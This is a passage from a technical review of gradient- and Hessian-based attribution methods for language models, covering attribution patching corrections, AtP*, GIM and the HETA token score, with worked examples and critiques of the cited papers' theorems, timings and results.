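Fisher Scope may also depend on the target more than it appears to. If only the target y and one alternative k are plausible, F is a multiple of (w_y − wₖ)(w_y − wₖ)ᵀ, where w_y and wₖ are their rows of W. Then u₁ is parallel to w_y − wₖ, and Fisher Scope ranks the tokens exactly as the gradient norm of f does. Because the logits are linear in h, the theorem of Singla and colleagues extends this to confident predictions with many alternatives, provided that the target is the most probable token. Temperature Scope has a similar connection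 to the target, because lengthening h raises the log-probability of any token whose logit is above the average, and the target's usually is.

A fairer comparison would be with the gradient norm of f itself, which also takes one backward pass. When there is an obvious wrong answer, the comparison could also include the contrastive gradient norm from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), which differentiates the target's logit minus that of a chosen alternative. If either matched Fisher Scope, the advantage would come from accounting for competing tokens rather than from ignoring the target.

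Another possibility is that the direction hardly matters. On the LLaMA models, the three Scopes scored within 0.04 of one another in every setting, and adding 255 more eigenvectors barely changed the result. This would happen if some tokens have large Jacobians in almost every direction and zeroing those tokens disrupts the model regardless of what it was about to predict. Projecting the Jacobians onto a random direction would test this with one backward pass per prompt.

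## Correcting activation-patching estimates with one Hessian-vector product

Activation patching replaces one of a model's activations with the corresponding activation from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Researchers use it to find which attention heads and neurons are responsible for a behaviour. For example, one prompt may ask which country Barcelona is in and the other which country Beijing is in. Copying one head's activation from the Beijing prompt into a run on the Barcelona prompt shows how much that head contributes to the answer "Spain".

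Let a be the component's activation on the original prompt and a + δ its activation on the other. With f now a function of that activation, the effect of the patch is

Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a)

Measuring the effect of each patch takes one forward pass per component and position. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching instead estimates every effect from the gradient, as Δ̂ = ∇f(a)ᵀδ, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

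The derivatives here are with respect to internal activations, but the mathematics is the same as for embeddings. Components take the place of tokens, so the Hessian has a block for each pair of components. The main practical difference is that the second prompt supplies a specific δ for every component.

### Adding the curvature along a known change

Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang analyse the error of attribution patching in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. By Taylor's theorem,

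Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the remainder is within the bound given earlier, L‖δ‖³/6. They therefore add ½ δᵀHδ to the gradient estimate.

The correction term depends only on curvature along the patch direction, so computing it takes one Hessian-vector product, as with a token edit. Computing the full diagonal block for a token's 4,096-coordinate state in Llama-3.1-8B would take 4,096 products.

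Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is the size of the missing curvature term relative to the gradient estimate. A score near 1 means that the curvature term could double the estimate or cancel it. They propose running attribution patching on all components, flagging those with a score above a threshold such as 0.3, and correcting only those.

Correcting only the flagged components saves less than it seems to, because calculating the score R already requires δᵀHδ. Once R is known, the one-step correction takes a single addition. In the paper's timing table for GPT-2, the selective procedure takes about 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 for attribution patching and 5.8 for correcting everything. The 1.9 seconds equals 1.6 plus 7% of the difference between 1.6 and 5.8, so it appears to leave out the time spent computing the scores. Flagging would still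 save work if the flagged components then received a correction that needs more computation.

### When one step overshoots

The more expensive correction is the stepwise version described earlier. With K equal steps, the remainder bound falls to L‖δ‖³/(6K²).

Take a head that attends to two tokens, where the attention weight on one of them is the logistic function of a score. Suppose a patch raises the score from −1 to 5. The weight rises from 0.269 to 0.993, a change of 0.724. At −1, the slope is 0.197 and the curvature is 0.091, which gives these estimates:

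| | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.180 | 0.455 |
| 1 step with curvature | 2.815 | 2.091 |
| 2 steps | 0.954 | 0.229 |
| 3 steps | 0.795 | 0.071 |
| 5 steps | 0.750 | 0.026 |
| 10 steps | 0.731 | 0.006 |

A single corrected step predicts a change of 2.8 in a weight that cannot exceed 1, because the curve bends upward at −1 but flattens soon after. Going from 5 to 10 steps reduces the error by a factor of about four, as the bound predicts. The reliability score is 1.39, so the procedure would flag this component, although the gradient estimate is much more accurate than the one-step correction.

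Ordinary gradients are even more accurate here. Integrated Gradients, applied to the path from a to a + δ with ten gradients taken at the midpoints of equal intervals, gives an estimate with an error of 0.0015 and needs about as much computation as five corrected steps.

### One product per component or one for all

A separate Hessian-vector product for each component gives the right second-order term for patching that component alone, but it isn't worth computing. By the operation counts given earlier, each additional product takes as much arithmetic as two forward passes, while a single patched forward pass gives the exact effect.

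A single Hessian-vector product with the changes to all components at once could be worthwhile. As with tokens, it gives each component's own curvature term, δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, plus its interactions with every other component. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), setting either input to zero changes the output by −1, which the gradient predicts exactly. The joint product adds ½ to each estimate, making both −½. These corrected estimates add up to the effect of setting both inputs to zero, but each is wrong for a patch to one input alone.

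Zhang and Wang define their correction with only the isolated term δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. But they say their implementation computes one joint Hessian-vector product for all components and reads each component's correction off it. Their timings fit the joint version. On an L40S GPU, attribution patching of Pythia-410M took 0.8 seconds per prompt and the correction took 2.2 seconds, or 2.8 times as long. Separate products for the model's 384 heads would take far longer. The measured overhead therefore doesn't show how long the isolated correction would take.

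Measuring the interactions between n components requires only n Hessian-vector products, not the order of n² that they state, just as one product per token covers every pair of tokens. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,024 products rather than about a million. The same products contain the isolated terms, so anyone who computes the isolated corrections can get the interactions with almost no extra computation.

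Interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that for a typical head in Qwen3-8B, the root-sum-square of its interactions was 5.8 times its own curvature term when they included 32 heads, and 77 times when they included all 1,152. Giving each head's change a random sign makes the interactions average to zero. But with a ratio of 77, it takes about 6,000 Hessian-vector products to reduce the noise to the size of the term itself, while computing a separate product for each head takes 1,152.

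### How much error the correction removes

Zhang and Wang tested five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The prompts came from three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it must complete a year so that a war ends after it began. The third task is factual completion. The table gives median relative errors against exact activation patching:

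| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Whole state of a token | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Neurons before activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
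| Neurons after activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons before activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons after activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

For neurons, a simpler remedy is to take the gradient with respect to the value after the activation function, which needs no second derivatives. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same intervention, as Kramár and colleagues note, but f is closer to linear in the value after it. In Pythia-410M, taking the gradient there reduces the error from 35.2% to 4.3%, compared with 11.7% for the Hessian correction.

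These results also weaken Zhang and Wang's main explanation, that the error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For neurons, most of the error disappears when the activation function is excluded from the approximation. Their evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which local curvature did not predict the network's curvature and a local correction made the error larger. But their local correction, ½φ″(z)δ², where φ is the activation function and z its input, omits the gradient of f at the neuron's output, which the chain rule requires as a factor. If that gradient is 0.01, the correction is 100 times too large. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a properly scaled local correction would fail. Their explanation is more convincing for attention heads, because they patch the head's output, which has no activation function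 of its own.

Medians over all components also hide the errors that matter most for finding the important ones. Zhang and Wang's primary measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. All components in this comparison are attention heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One product | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | Integrated Hessians |
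|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | – |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 28.5 |
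| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | – |

The best result at larger scale is for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, where five steps removed 82% of the error. On factual completion, one Hessian-vector product removed only 4 to 17% of the error, and five steps removed 6 to 23%. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, one product more than doubled the error because the patches are too large for a single quadratic estimate, as in the attention example. A third-order expansion and a Gauss-Newton correction also failed there, and five steps reduced the error only from 22.3 to 18.0.

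The share of error removed also depends on the choice of output. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, one Hessian-vector product removed 72% of the error when f was the raw logit and 62% when it was the log-probability, which has extra curvature from the softmax.

The reliability score catches most large errors but also gives many false alarms. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

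### Comparisons with Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians

By Zhang and Wang's count, five corrected steps take as many backward passes as ten steps of Integrated Gradients. With the number of backward passes matched this way, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks. The corrected steps did better on the other two, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B with IOI prompts, by about 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

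On the IOI prompts with Pythia-410M, five corrected steps had an error of 18.03%, slightly below the 18.47% of Integrated Gradients with 35 steps. But Integrated Gradients with 10 steps had a lower error than either, at 17.26%, so beating the 35-step version with five corrected steps is less impressive than it sounds.

More steps should not have made Integrated Gradients worse. When only one component moves from a to a + δ, the exact integral of its gradient equals the effect of the patch, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. The number of steps also doesn't easily explain the errors of around 40% on Gemma-2-2B's factual prompts, especially since the two methods agree so closely. Rounding, or a difference between the measured patches and the integrated paths, could have kept the error from falling further. Until someone finds the cause, these rows are weak evidence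 about which approximation is better.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task, because 1,024 heads and 10 steps require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Their own corrections took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. But exact activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a twentieth of the arithmetic of Integrated Gradients, so by the same estimate it would take little more than one GPU-day. There is therefore no reason to integrate along a separate path for each head, since one forward pass gives the exact effect of patching it. Moving all the components together reduces Integrated Gradients to S passes per prompt for S steps, but the results then include interactions, as those of the joint product do.

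Integrated Hessians did worse than five corrected steps on all nine tasks. Zhang and Wang attribute this to its weight of ¼ on δᵀHδ, where a Taylor correction needs ½. The other ¼ is missing because only part of the method was used. The formula for the method's diagonal also includes a first-order term, which varies along the path and contributes that ¼. With a single component, the complete table adds up to the exact effect.

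### Does it find better circuits?

A circuit is a small set of components that together account for a behaviour, so finding one depends on ranking components correctly. In GPT-2 on IOI, one head had a true effect of 0.765, the 7th largest, but attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. It also raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%.

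On Greater-Than, the correction also recovered more of the five most important heads:

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| One product | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| Five steps | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 73.0% | 80.0% |

The gains are very small across whole rankings. Correlations with the true order changed by at most 0.015 in six settings. A score for the quality of the top five fell in three of those settings, rose in one and stayed the same in two.

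Zhang and Wang also used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps only the selected connections between components and tests whether the model still behaves as before. They computed an isolated correction for each connection. The five-step correction beat both attribution patching and the joint form of Integrated Gradients on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where Integrated Gradients recovered much more of the model's performance, scoring 3.29 compared with 2.15 for the five-step correction. The correction with one Hessian-vector product was less consistent and sometimes did worse than attribution patching. These are the method's strongest results, but they required the more compute-intensive isolated calculation.

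### Repairs that avoid second derivatives

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\* to fix two failures, one of which is saturated attention. If the patch in the logistic example lowered the score from 5 to −1 instead, the gradient and curvature at 5 would both miss most of the change, as on the plateaus discussed earlier. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

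The other failure is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total drops to 0.01. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This makes it unlikely that an accidental cancellation hides an important component. Kramár and colleagues then patch the highest-ranked components exactly, so overestimates do little harm. They also test random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect they missed.

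On Pythia-410M's attention heads, Zhang and Wang report an error of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% with one Hessian-vector product. This was not a fair test of AtP\*, because they wrote their own version, and its gradient-blocking rule is different from the original's. They describe it as suppressing components that change activation region. They also patched head outputs, while AtP\*'s attention repair is for queries and keys.

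*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, a method that changes the backward pass to handle components that compensate for one another. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with the same value. Lowering either attention score alone doesn't change the output, because the weight moves to the other token, but lowering both does. GIM computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights out so that such scores no longer get a gradient near zero. It also treats the scale factor in normalization layers as a constant.

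GIM's third change halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. In Edin and colleagues' example, a query 4x and a key 5x have the product 20x². Setting x from 3 to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360. Halving the gradient gives the right answer, and so does a Hessian correction, because the function is quadratic. If x instead moves from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The Hessian correction is still exact, but halving the gradient gives 60.

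Zhang and Wang found that GIM had larger errors than attribution patching in 12 of the 13 settings in the table above and recovered fewer of the top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. But they measured the effect of patching one head at a time, while GIM estimates the effect of changing several components together. In the attention example, changing any one attention score alone has no effect, so GIM's nonzero estimate counts as an error. Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for GIM on the circuit benchmark, which removes many connections at once.

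*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique distributes the output score backward through the layers, keeping the total constant.

### Exact measurements are cheaper than products

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang published an alternative that uses a few exact patches to correct the remaining gradient estimates. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign. Their method patches 64 neurons chosen across the range of estimated effects, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It also patches the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

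They compared this with the earlier Hessian corrections on Gemma-2-9B, where each tested layer has 14,336 neurons. Errors are total absolute error divided by total absolute effect, and times are in seconds per layer.

| | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
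| One product for each of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five steps for each of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Exact patches and a shared correction | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. Based on the operation count, it should take only as long as two, but they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

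Hessian-vector products may still help decide which components to patch exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang used 400 products with random signs, spread over 50 prompts, to learn which attention heads tend to have large errors. On factual completion with 128 exact patches per prompt, choosing heads this way gave 31 to 35% lower error than patching those with the largest estimates, with equal projected compute over 10,000 prompts. With only 16 patches per prompt, it raised the error by 5 to 17%. For an analysis of 100 prompts, the products never helped enough to justify the compute they used.

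## HETA: a token score built on diagonal Hessian blocks

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) gives each prompt token one score that combines second derivatives with the measured effect of masking the token. Pramanik and colleagues designed it for decoder-only models and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The score for token i is

Aᵢ = Mᵢ (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

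The gate Mᵢ comes from attention, Sᵢ measures curvature in the token's own Hessian block, and Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

An earlier workshop paper by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, calls the method HEAT but has the same formulas and theorems.

### The attention gate

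A token can affect the prediction only if information from it reaches the last position of the prompt, and in a transformer attention is what moves information between positions. For every layer and head, the gate multiplies an estimate of how much attention leads from token i to the prediction by the size of the vector that the head passes on from that token:

Mᵢ = (1/Z) Σ Φ(i) · ‖vᵢW‖₁

The sum runs over layers and heads. Φ comes from attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through successive layers to include indirect paths. The vector vᵢ is the token's value in that head, W is the head's output matrix, and the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of a vector's entries. The norm matters because a token can receive a lot of attention and still pass on a vector close to zero. Dividing by Z makes the gates sum to 1.

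Pramanik and colleagues describe the paths as ending at the target's position. But in a decoder-only model, the position before the target produces the prediction, and attention at the target's own position affects only later tokens, so the paths must end at the last prompt token. The published algorithm feeds the model only the prompt, which fits this reading.

The HETA paper also proves that a token with a gate of zero gets a score of zero, which follows directly because the gate multiplies the score. With ordinary softmax attention, every earlier token has a positive weight, so the gate is almost never exactly zero and mostly scales scores up or down.

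That scaling can override a token's measured effect. Suppose there are two possible outputs, and masking one token lowers the target's probability from 99% to 50%, a KL divergence of 0.64. If its gate is 0.001 and its curvature is negligible, its score is about 0.0003. Another token with a KL divergence of 0.01 and a gate of 0.2 scores 0.001, three times as much. Pramanik and colleagues argue that attention weights don't reliably measure influence, partly because they miss effects that pass through the feedforward layers. They reply in an appendix that the gate covers such effects through Hessian-based sensitivity, but the formula for M contains only attention weights and value vectors.

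### The curvature and masking terms

For the curvature term, HETA uses separate probes for each token. Let rₖ be a vector of d random signs. Then

Sᵢ ≈ (1/m) Σₖ ‖Hᵢᵢrₖ‖₁

where the sum runs over m probes, so a prompt of T tokens takes T × m Hessian-vector products. Pramanik and colleagues call this a Hutchinson estimator, but it adds up absolute values instead of estimating the trace, so positive and negative curvature in different coordinates cannot cancel. They do not give the value of m that they used.

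The HETA paper also offers Fisher information as a replacement for the Hessian to improve numerical stability, but doesn't say which results use it. An anonymous draft of *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?* has the same estimator without the Fisher option.

The masking term applies the KL formula given earlier to the predictions before and after masking token i. It needs no derivatives, only one forward pass per token plus one for the original prompt. The mask can be a zero vector, an average embedding or a vector reserved for masking. As with AOPC, this choice can change the result.

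### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the prompt is "The sky is", the target is "blue", and the only alternative is "grey". The numbers in this example are invented. Each embedding has two coordinates, and the model has one layer with one head.

The rollout values for the three tokens are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the norms of their projected values are 1, 4 and 1.2. The products are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. They sum to 2, so the gates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

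Let the diagonal blocks be

H_The = [0.2, 0; 0, 0.2]

H_sky = [2, 1; 1, −1]

H_is = [1, −1; −1, 1]

For "sky", the probe (1, 1) gives (3, 0) and the probe (1, −1) gives (1, 2). Both results have a 1-norm of 3, so S is 3. For "is", the same probes give (0, 0) and (2, −2), whose 1-norms are 0 and 4, so S is their mean, 2. These averages are exact because the two remaining sign vectors only flip the signs of the results, which leaves the norms unchanged. A single probe would have given either 0 or 4 for "is".

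The model originally gives "blue" a probability of 80%. This falls to 75% without "The", to 20% without "sky" and to 50% without "is". With β = γ = 0.5, the scores are:

| Token | Gate M | Curvature S | KL divergence I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| sky | 0.6 | 3 | 0.832 | 1.150 |
| is | 0.3 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.329 |

The score for "sky" is 0.6 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.832) = 1.150. Curvature accounts for 78% of this score, even though β and γ are equal.

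The balance depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a model multiplies its embeddings by 10 before the first layer, differentiating with respect to the embeddings before that step instead of after it makes S 100 times as large but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. In the example, S for "sky" would become 300, and masking would hardly affect the score. The formula does not put the two terms on a common scale, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 can balance them differently in different models.

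### Windows, low rank and layer subsets

The published algorithm first runs the model on the full prompt and stores its prediction. It then divides the prompt into windows, by default 512 tokens long and overlapping by half. Within each window, it calculates the gate, the curvature and the KL divergence for every token. If a token belongs to two windows, the algorithm averages its values before combining them into a score.

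The algorithm normalizes the gates within each window, which removes differences in total weight between windows. Suppose attention from a window near the target has a total weight of 9 before normalization, and attention from a distant window has a total of 1. Both totals become 1, so tokens in the distant window gain a factor of nine relative to those near the target. This doesn't affect prompts that fit in one window.

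The algorithm does not make clear how the windows affect the other two terms. One line restricts the calculation to the tokens in the window, but the formulas for S and I still use the Hessian and embeddings of the full prompt. If the model always runs on the full prompt, windowing changes neither S nor I and repeats the work for tokens that fall in two windows. Running the model on each window separately would save computation but change the prediction being explained.

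By default, HETA also approximates each token's block at rank 64. With the randomized method described earlier, this takes 128 Hessian-vector products per block. Direct probes take m, so the approximation reduces the number of products only if m is more than 128. Pramanik and colleagues analyze the error of a single low-rank approximation of the whole Hessian, although they describe their implementation as working block by block.

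When HETA computes curvature in only some layers, as it does for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its algorithm restricts the gate to the same layers. As written, the algorithm would then compute the gate using value vectors only from that model's last six layers, where the vectors already mix information from many tokens.

To explain an answer of several tokens, HETA calculates a separate score for each target token and adds the scores. Each target has its own log-probability and therefore its own Hessian, so the curvature terms need new products for each target, although Pramanik and colleagues say the same Hessian blocks are reused. One masked forward pass over the prompt and answer can supply the KL divergences for all the targets.

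### What the random probes measure

In their theoretical appendix, Pramanik and colleagues define S as the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in token i's row of blocks, but the algorithm uses only the diagonal block. For x₁x₂, each input has an S of 1 under the definition and 0 under the algorithm. In the three-token example, if "sky" and "is" also shared the cross-token block [2, 0; 0, 1], their values of S under the definition would be 8 and 7 instead of 3 and 2.

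Omitting the off-diagonal blocks doesn't reduce the number of Hessian-vector products, because each product already contains the parts for all the other tokens, which the algorithm discards. Adding up the 1-norms of those parts would include cross-token curvature in the score with hardly any extra computation.

Even within the diagonal block, the probes do not estimate the sum of absolute entries. Each coordinate of Hᵢᵢrₖ is a sum of one row's entries with random signs, so many of them cancel. By Khintchine's inequality, the average absolute value of such a sum is between 0.71 and 1 times the row's 2-norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. More probes reduce the noise but don't bring the average closer to the sum of absolute entries.

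Consider two rows with 4,096 entries each. One has a single entry of 64 and zeros elsewhere, and the other has 4,096 entries of 1. Both have a 2-norm of 64:

| | Sum of absolute entries | Average from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4,096 entries of 1 | 4,096 | about 51 |

By the definition, the second row is 64 times as important as the first, but by the probe average it is slightly less important. The probe average is a reasonable measure of curvature, but results about one quantity do not necessarily apply to the other.

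This difference also affects the error bound for low-rank approximation. As noted earlier, the factor of √d is too small for the appendix's definition, although Pramanik and colleagues use the correct norm inequality for the whole Hessian elsewhere in that appendix. However, √d is correct for the quantity the algorithm estimates, because the 1-norm of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its 2-norm, and the average 2-norm of a block times a random sign vector is at most the block's Frobenius norm. That part of the bound therefore holds for the average over all probes, but it does not cover the sampling noise from using a finite number of them.

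The bound for the KL term is much looser. It assumes every vocabulary item has a probability of at least μ and multiplies the change in the predictions by 1/μ. Since the probabilities sum to 1, μ cannot exceed 1 divided by the vocabulary size. With 50,000 items, the multiplier is at least 50,000, and it is far larger for a real prediction in which most items have near-zero probability.

### What masking already captures

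Masking one token measures its full individual effect, including its own curvature and all higher-order terms. Summing the effects of separate masks misses only the interactions between tokens masked together. Pramanik and colleagues derive a version of this result. They show that, to second order, the error in the sum depends on the off-diagonal blocks if the KL divergences match the changes in log-probability. Yet the probes omit those blocks and add curvature from the diagonal blocks, which masking already includes.

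The masking term also means HETA can handle the saturated predictions that motivated the use of second derivatives, even where its Hessian term is nearly zero. In the earlier example of a confident prediction, an edit lowers the target's probability from 99.3% to 27%. The curvature at the original input is only 0.007, but the KL divergence is 1.27, so with equal weights, masking supplies more than 99% of the combined value.

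Both terms can miss inputs that carry redundant information. In the earlier example of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1,1), the Hessian is zero and removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so HETA gives both inputs a score of zero.

HETA scores also have no sign. Suppose the target and one alternative each have a probability of 50%. Masking token A lowers the target's probability to 10%, and masking token B raises it to 90%. Token A supports the target and token B opposes it, but both have a KL divergence of 0.51. The curvature term uses absolute values, so it does not recover the sign. Subtracting the target's log-probability with the token masked from its log-probability without masking would show the direction without further forward passes.

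### Problems with the theorems

One theoretical argument for HETA is a lower bound on the error of a gradient-only estimate. The earlier example of x₁x₂ showed that this bound can fail when the Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs. The bound would hold if all the eigenvalues had the same sign. The Gauss-Newton term meets that condition, but its rank is at most d. For any prompt longer than one token, some of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, which makes the lower bound zero as well.

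The main theorem concerns a set R of masked tokens. Pramanik and colleagues define the faithfulness error as

|f(X) − f(X_R) − Σᵢ Aᵢ|

where X_R is the prompt with those tokens masked and the sum runs over the tokens in R. They start from upper bounds on the errors of a gradient-only and a KL-only method. They then claim that HETA's error is at most the smaller bound, minus a multiple of β times the diagonal curvature and a multiple of γ times the drops in log-probability, plus a third-order remainder.

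The theorem cannot hold in general, because it allows β to be any non-negative number. If there is any diagonal curvature, a large enough β makes the bound negative, but the error is an absolute value and can't be negative. The proof subtracts the scores from the error bounds, but adding a positive amount to an estimate reduces its error only if the estimate was too low. For example, suppose masking a token lowers f by 1, its KL divergence is also 1, and M and γ are both 1. The KL term alone is then exact, and adding a curvature term of 0.5 creates an error of 0.5.

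The theorem also assumes that each KL divergence is close to the drop in the target's log-probability. This is often reasonable when the target was almost certain. For token B above, however, the KL divergence is 0.51 but the log-probability rises by 0.59 instead of dropping, so the two quantities differ by 1.10.

Pramanik and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the score by replacing the KL divergence with the drop in log-probability. This requires the KL divergence to be no larger than the drop, which they say they checked empirically. But the KL divergence is the average drop over all possible targets, weighted by their probabilities before masking. Whenever masking changes these probabilities, some targets have a smaller drop than the average, so the condition cannot hold for every target.

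HETA's gates sum to 1, so the total score is a weighted average of the tokens' combined values, not their sum. This contradicts the HETA paper's claim that the scores approximately add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt if interactions are small. For example, if 100 tokens each lower f by 0.1 when masked and do not interact, masking all of them lowers f by 10. If every gate is 0.01 and every KL divergence is 0.1, then with β = 0 and γ = 1 the scores add up to only 0.1.

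Another theorem presents HETA as the solution to a least-squares problem in which β and γ are chosen to make sums of scores match measured drops in f as closely as possible. The resulting scores are optimal among those of this form, but the same is true of any formula with two adjustable weights. In the example with 100 tokens, the best fit with β = 0 has γ = 100. Pramanik and colleagues instead set both weights to 0.5 after comparing five pairs that each sum to 1, so the optimality result does not apply to the scores they evaluate.

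A stability lemma bounds how much a token's score can change when its embedding moves slightly. Its proof covers changes in S and I but treats the gate as fixed. Moving an embedding also changes the attention weights and value vectors, so a complete bound needs a term for the gate.

Without these guarantees, HETA is a heuristic, and only experiments can show how well it ranks tokens. The curvature term is justified only if HETA outperforms the simpler score MᵢIᵢ, which needs only forward passes. Each Hessian probe takes about as much arithmetic as two more forward passes, so a fair comparison would also spend the same amount of computation on masking selected pairs of tokens, which measures the interactions that HETA's probes leave out.

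## HETA's reported accuracy and running time

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats nine other attribution methods on all four language models they tested, and that its accuracy falls when they remove the Hessian term. But some of the reported scores lie outside the range the metrics' definitions allow, and the reported running times are far too short for the algorithm as written.

### Models, prompts and labels

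The four models are Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 Medium 14B and Llama 3.1 70B. Three of the datasets come from the experiments in *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024). In LongRA, the model completes a pair of related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", with a distracting sentence in between. In TellMeWhy, it explains why a character in a short story did something, and in WikiBio, it continues a biography.

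In the versions that Zhao and Shan used, these prompts average only 35 to 50 tokens, and the datasets have at most 149 items for LongRA, 200 for TellMeWhy and 238 for WikiBio. Pramanik and colleagues report a sequence length of 512 tokens and average their ablations over 1,000 random instances per dataset, so they must have used larger versions of the datasets or drawn some items repeatedly. Prompt length also matters for the running times.

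The fourth dataset, built for the HETA paper, has 2,000 items. Each item joins part of a story summary to a science passage, followed by a question that the passage answers. The target is the first token of the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the tokens needed to answer, and only tokens marked by both count as correct. The automatic labels had a precision of about 93% and a recall of about 88% when compared with two human experts' labels on 200 of the items.

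The labels are therefore fairly accurate, but they mark the text a reader needs rather than the text the model used. One example question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A large model can answer "leaves" from memory, and faithful attribution scores for the passage would then be low.

The competing methods include ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces random groups of tokens with plausible alternatives and raises the scores of tokens whose replacement lowers the target's probability. Integrated Gradients is the only purely gradient-based method in the main comparison, and it often performed worse than the simpler Input x Gradient in the Jacobian Scopes tests.

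### A huge lead on one metric and a tiny one on another

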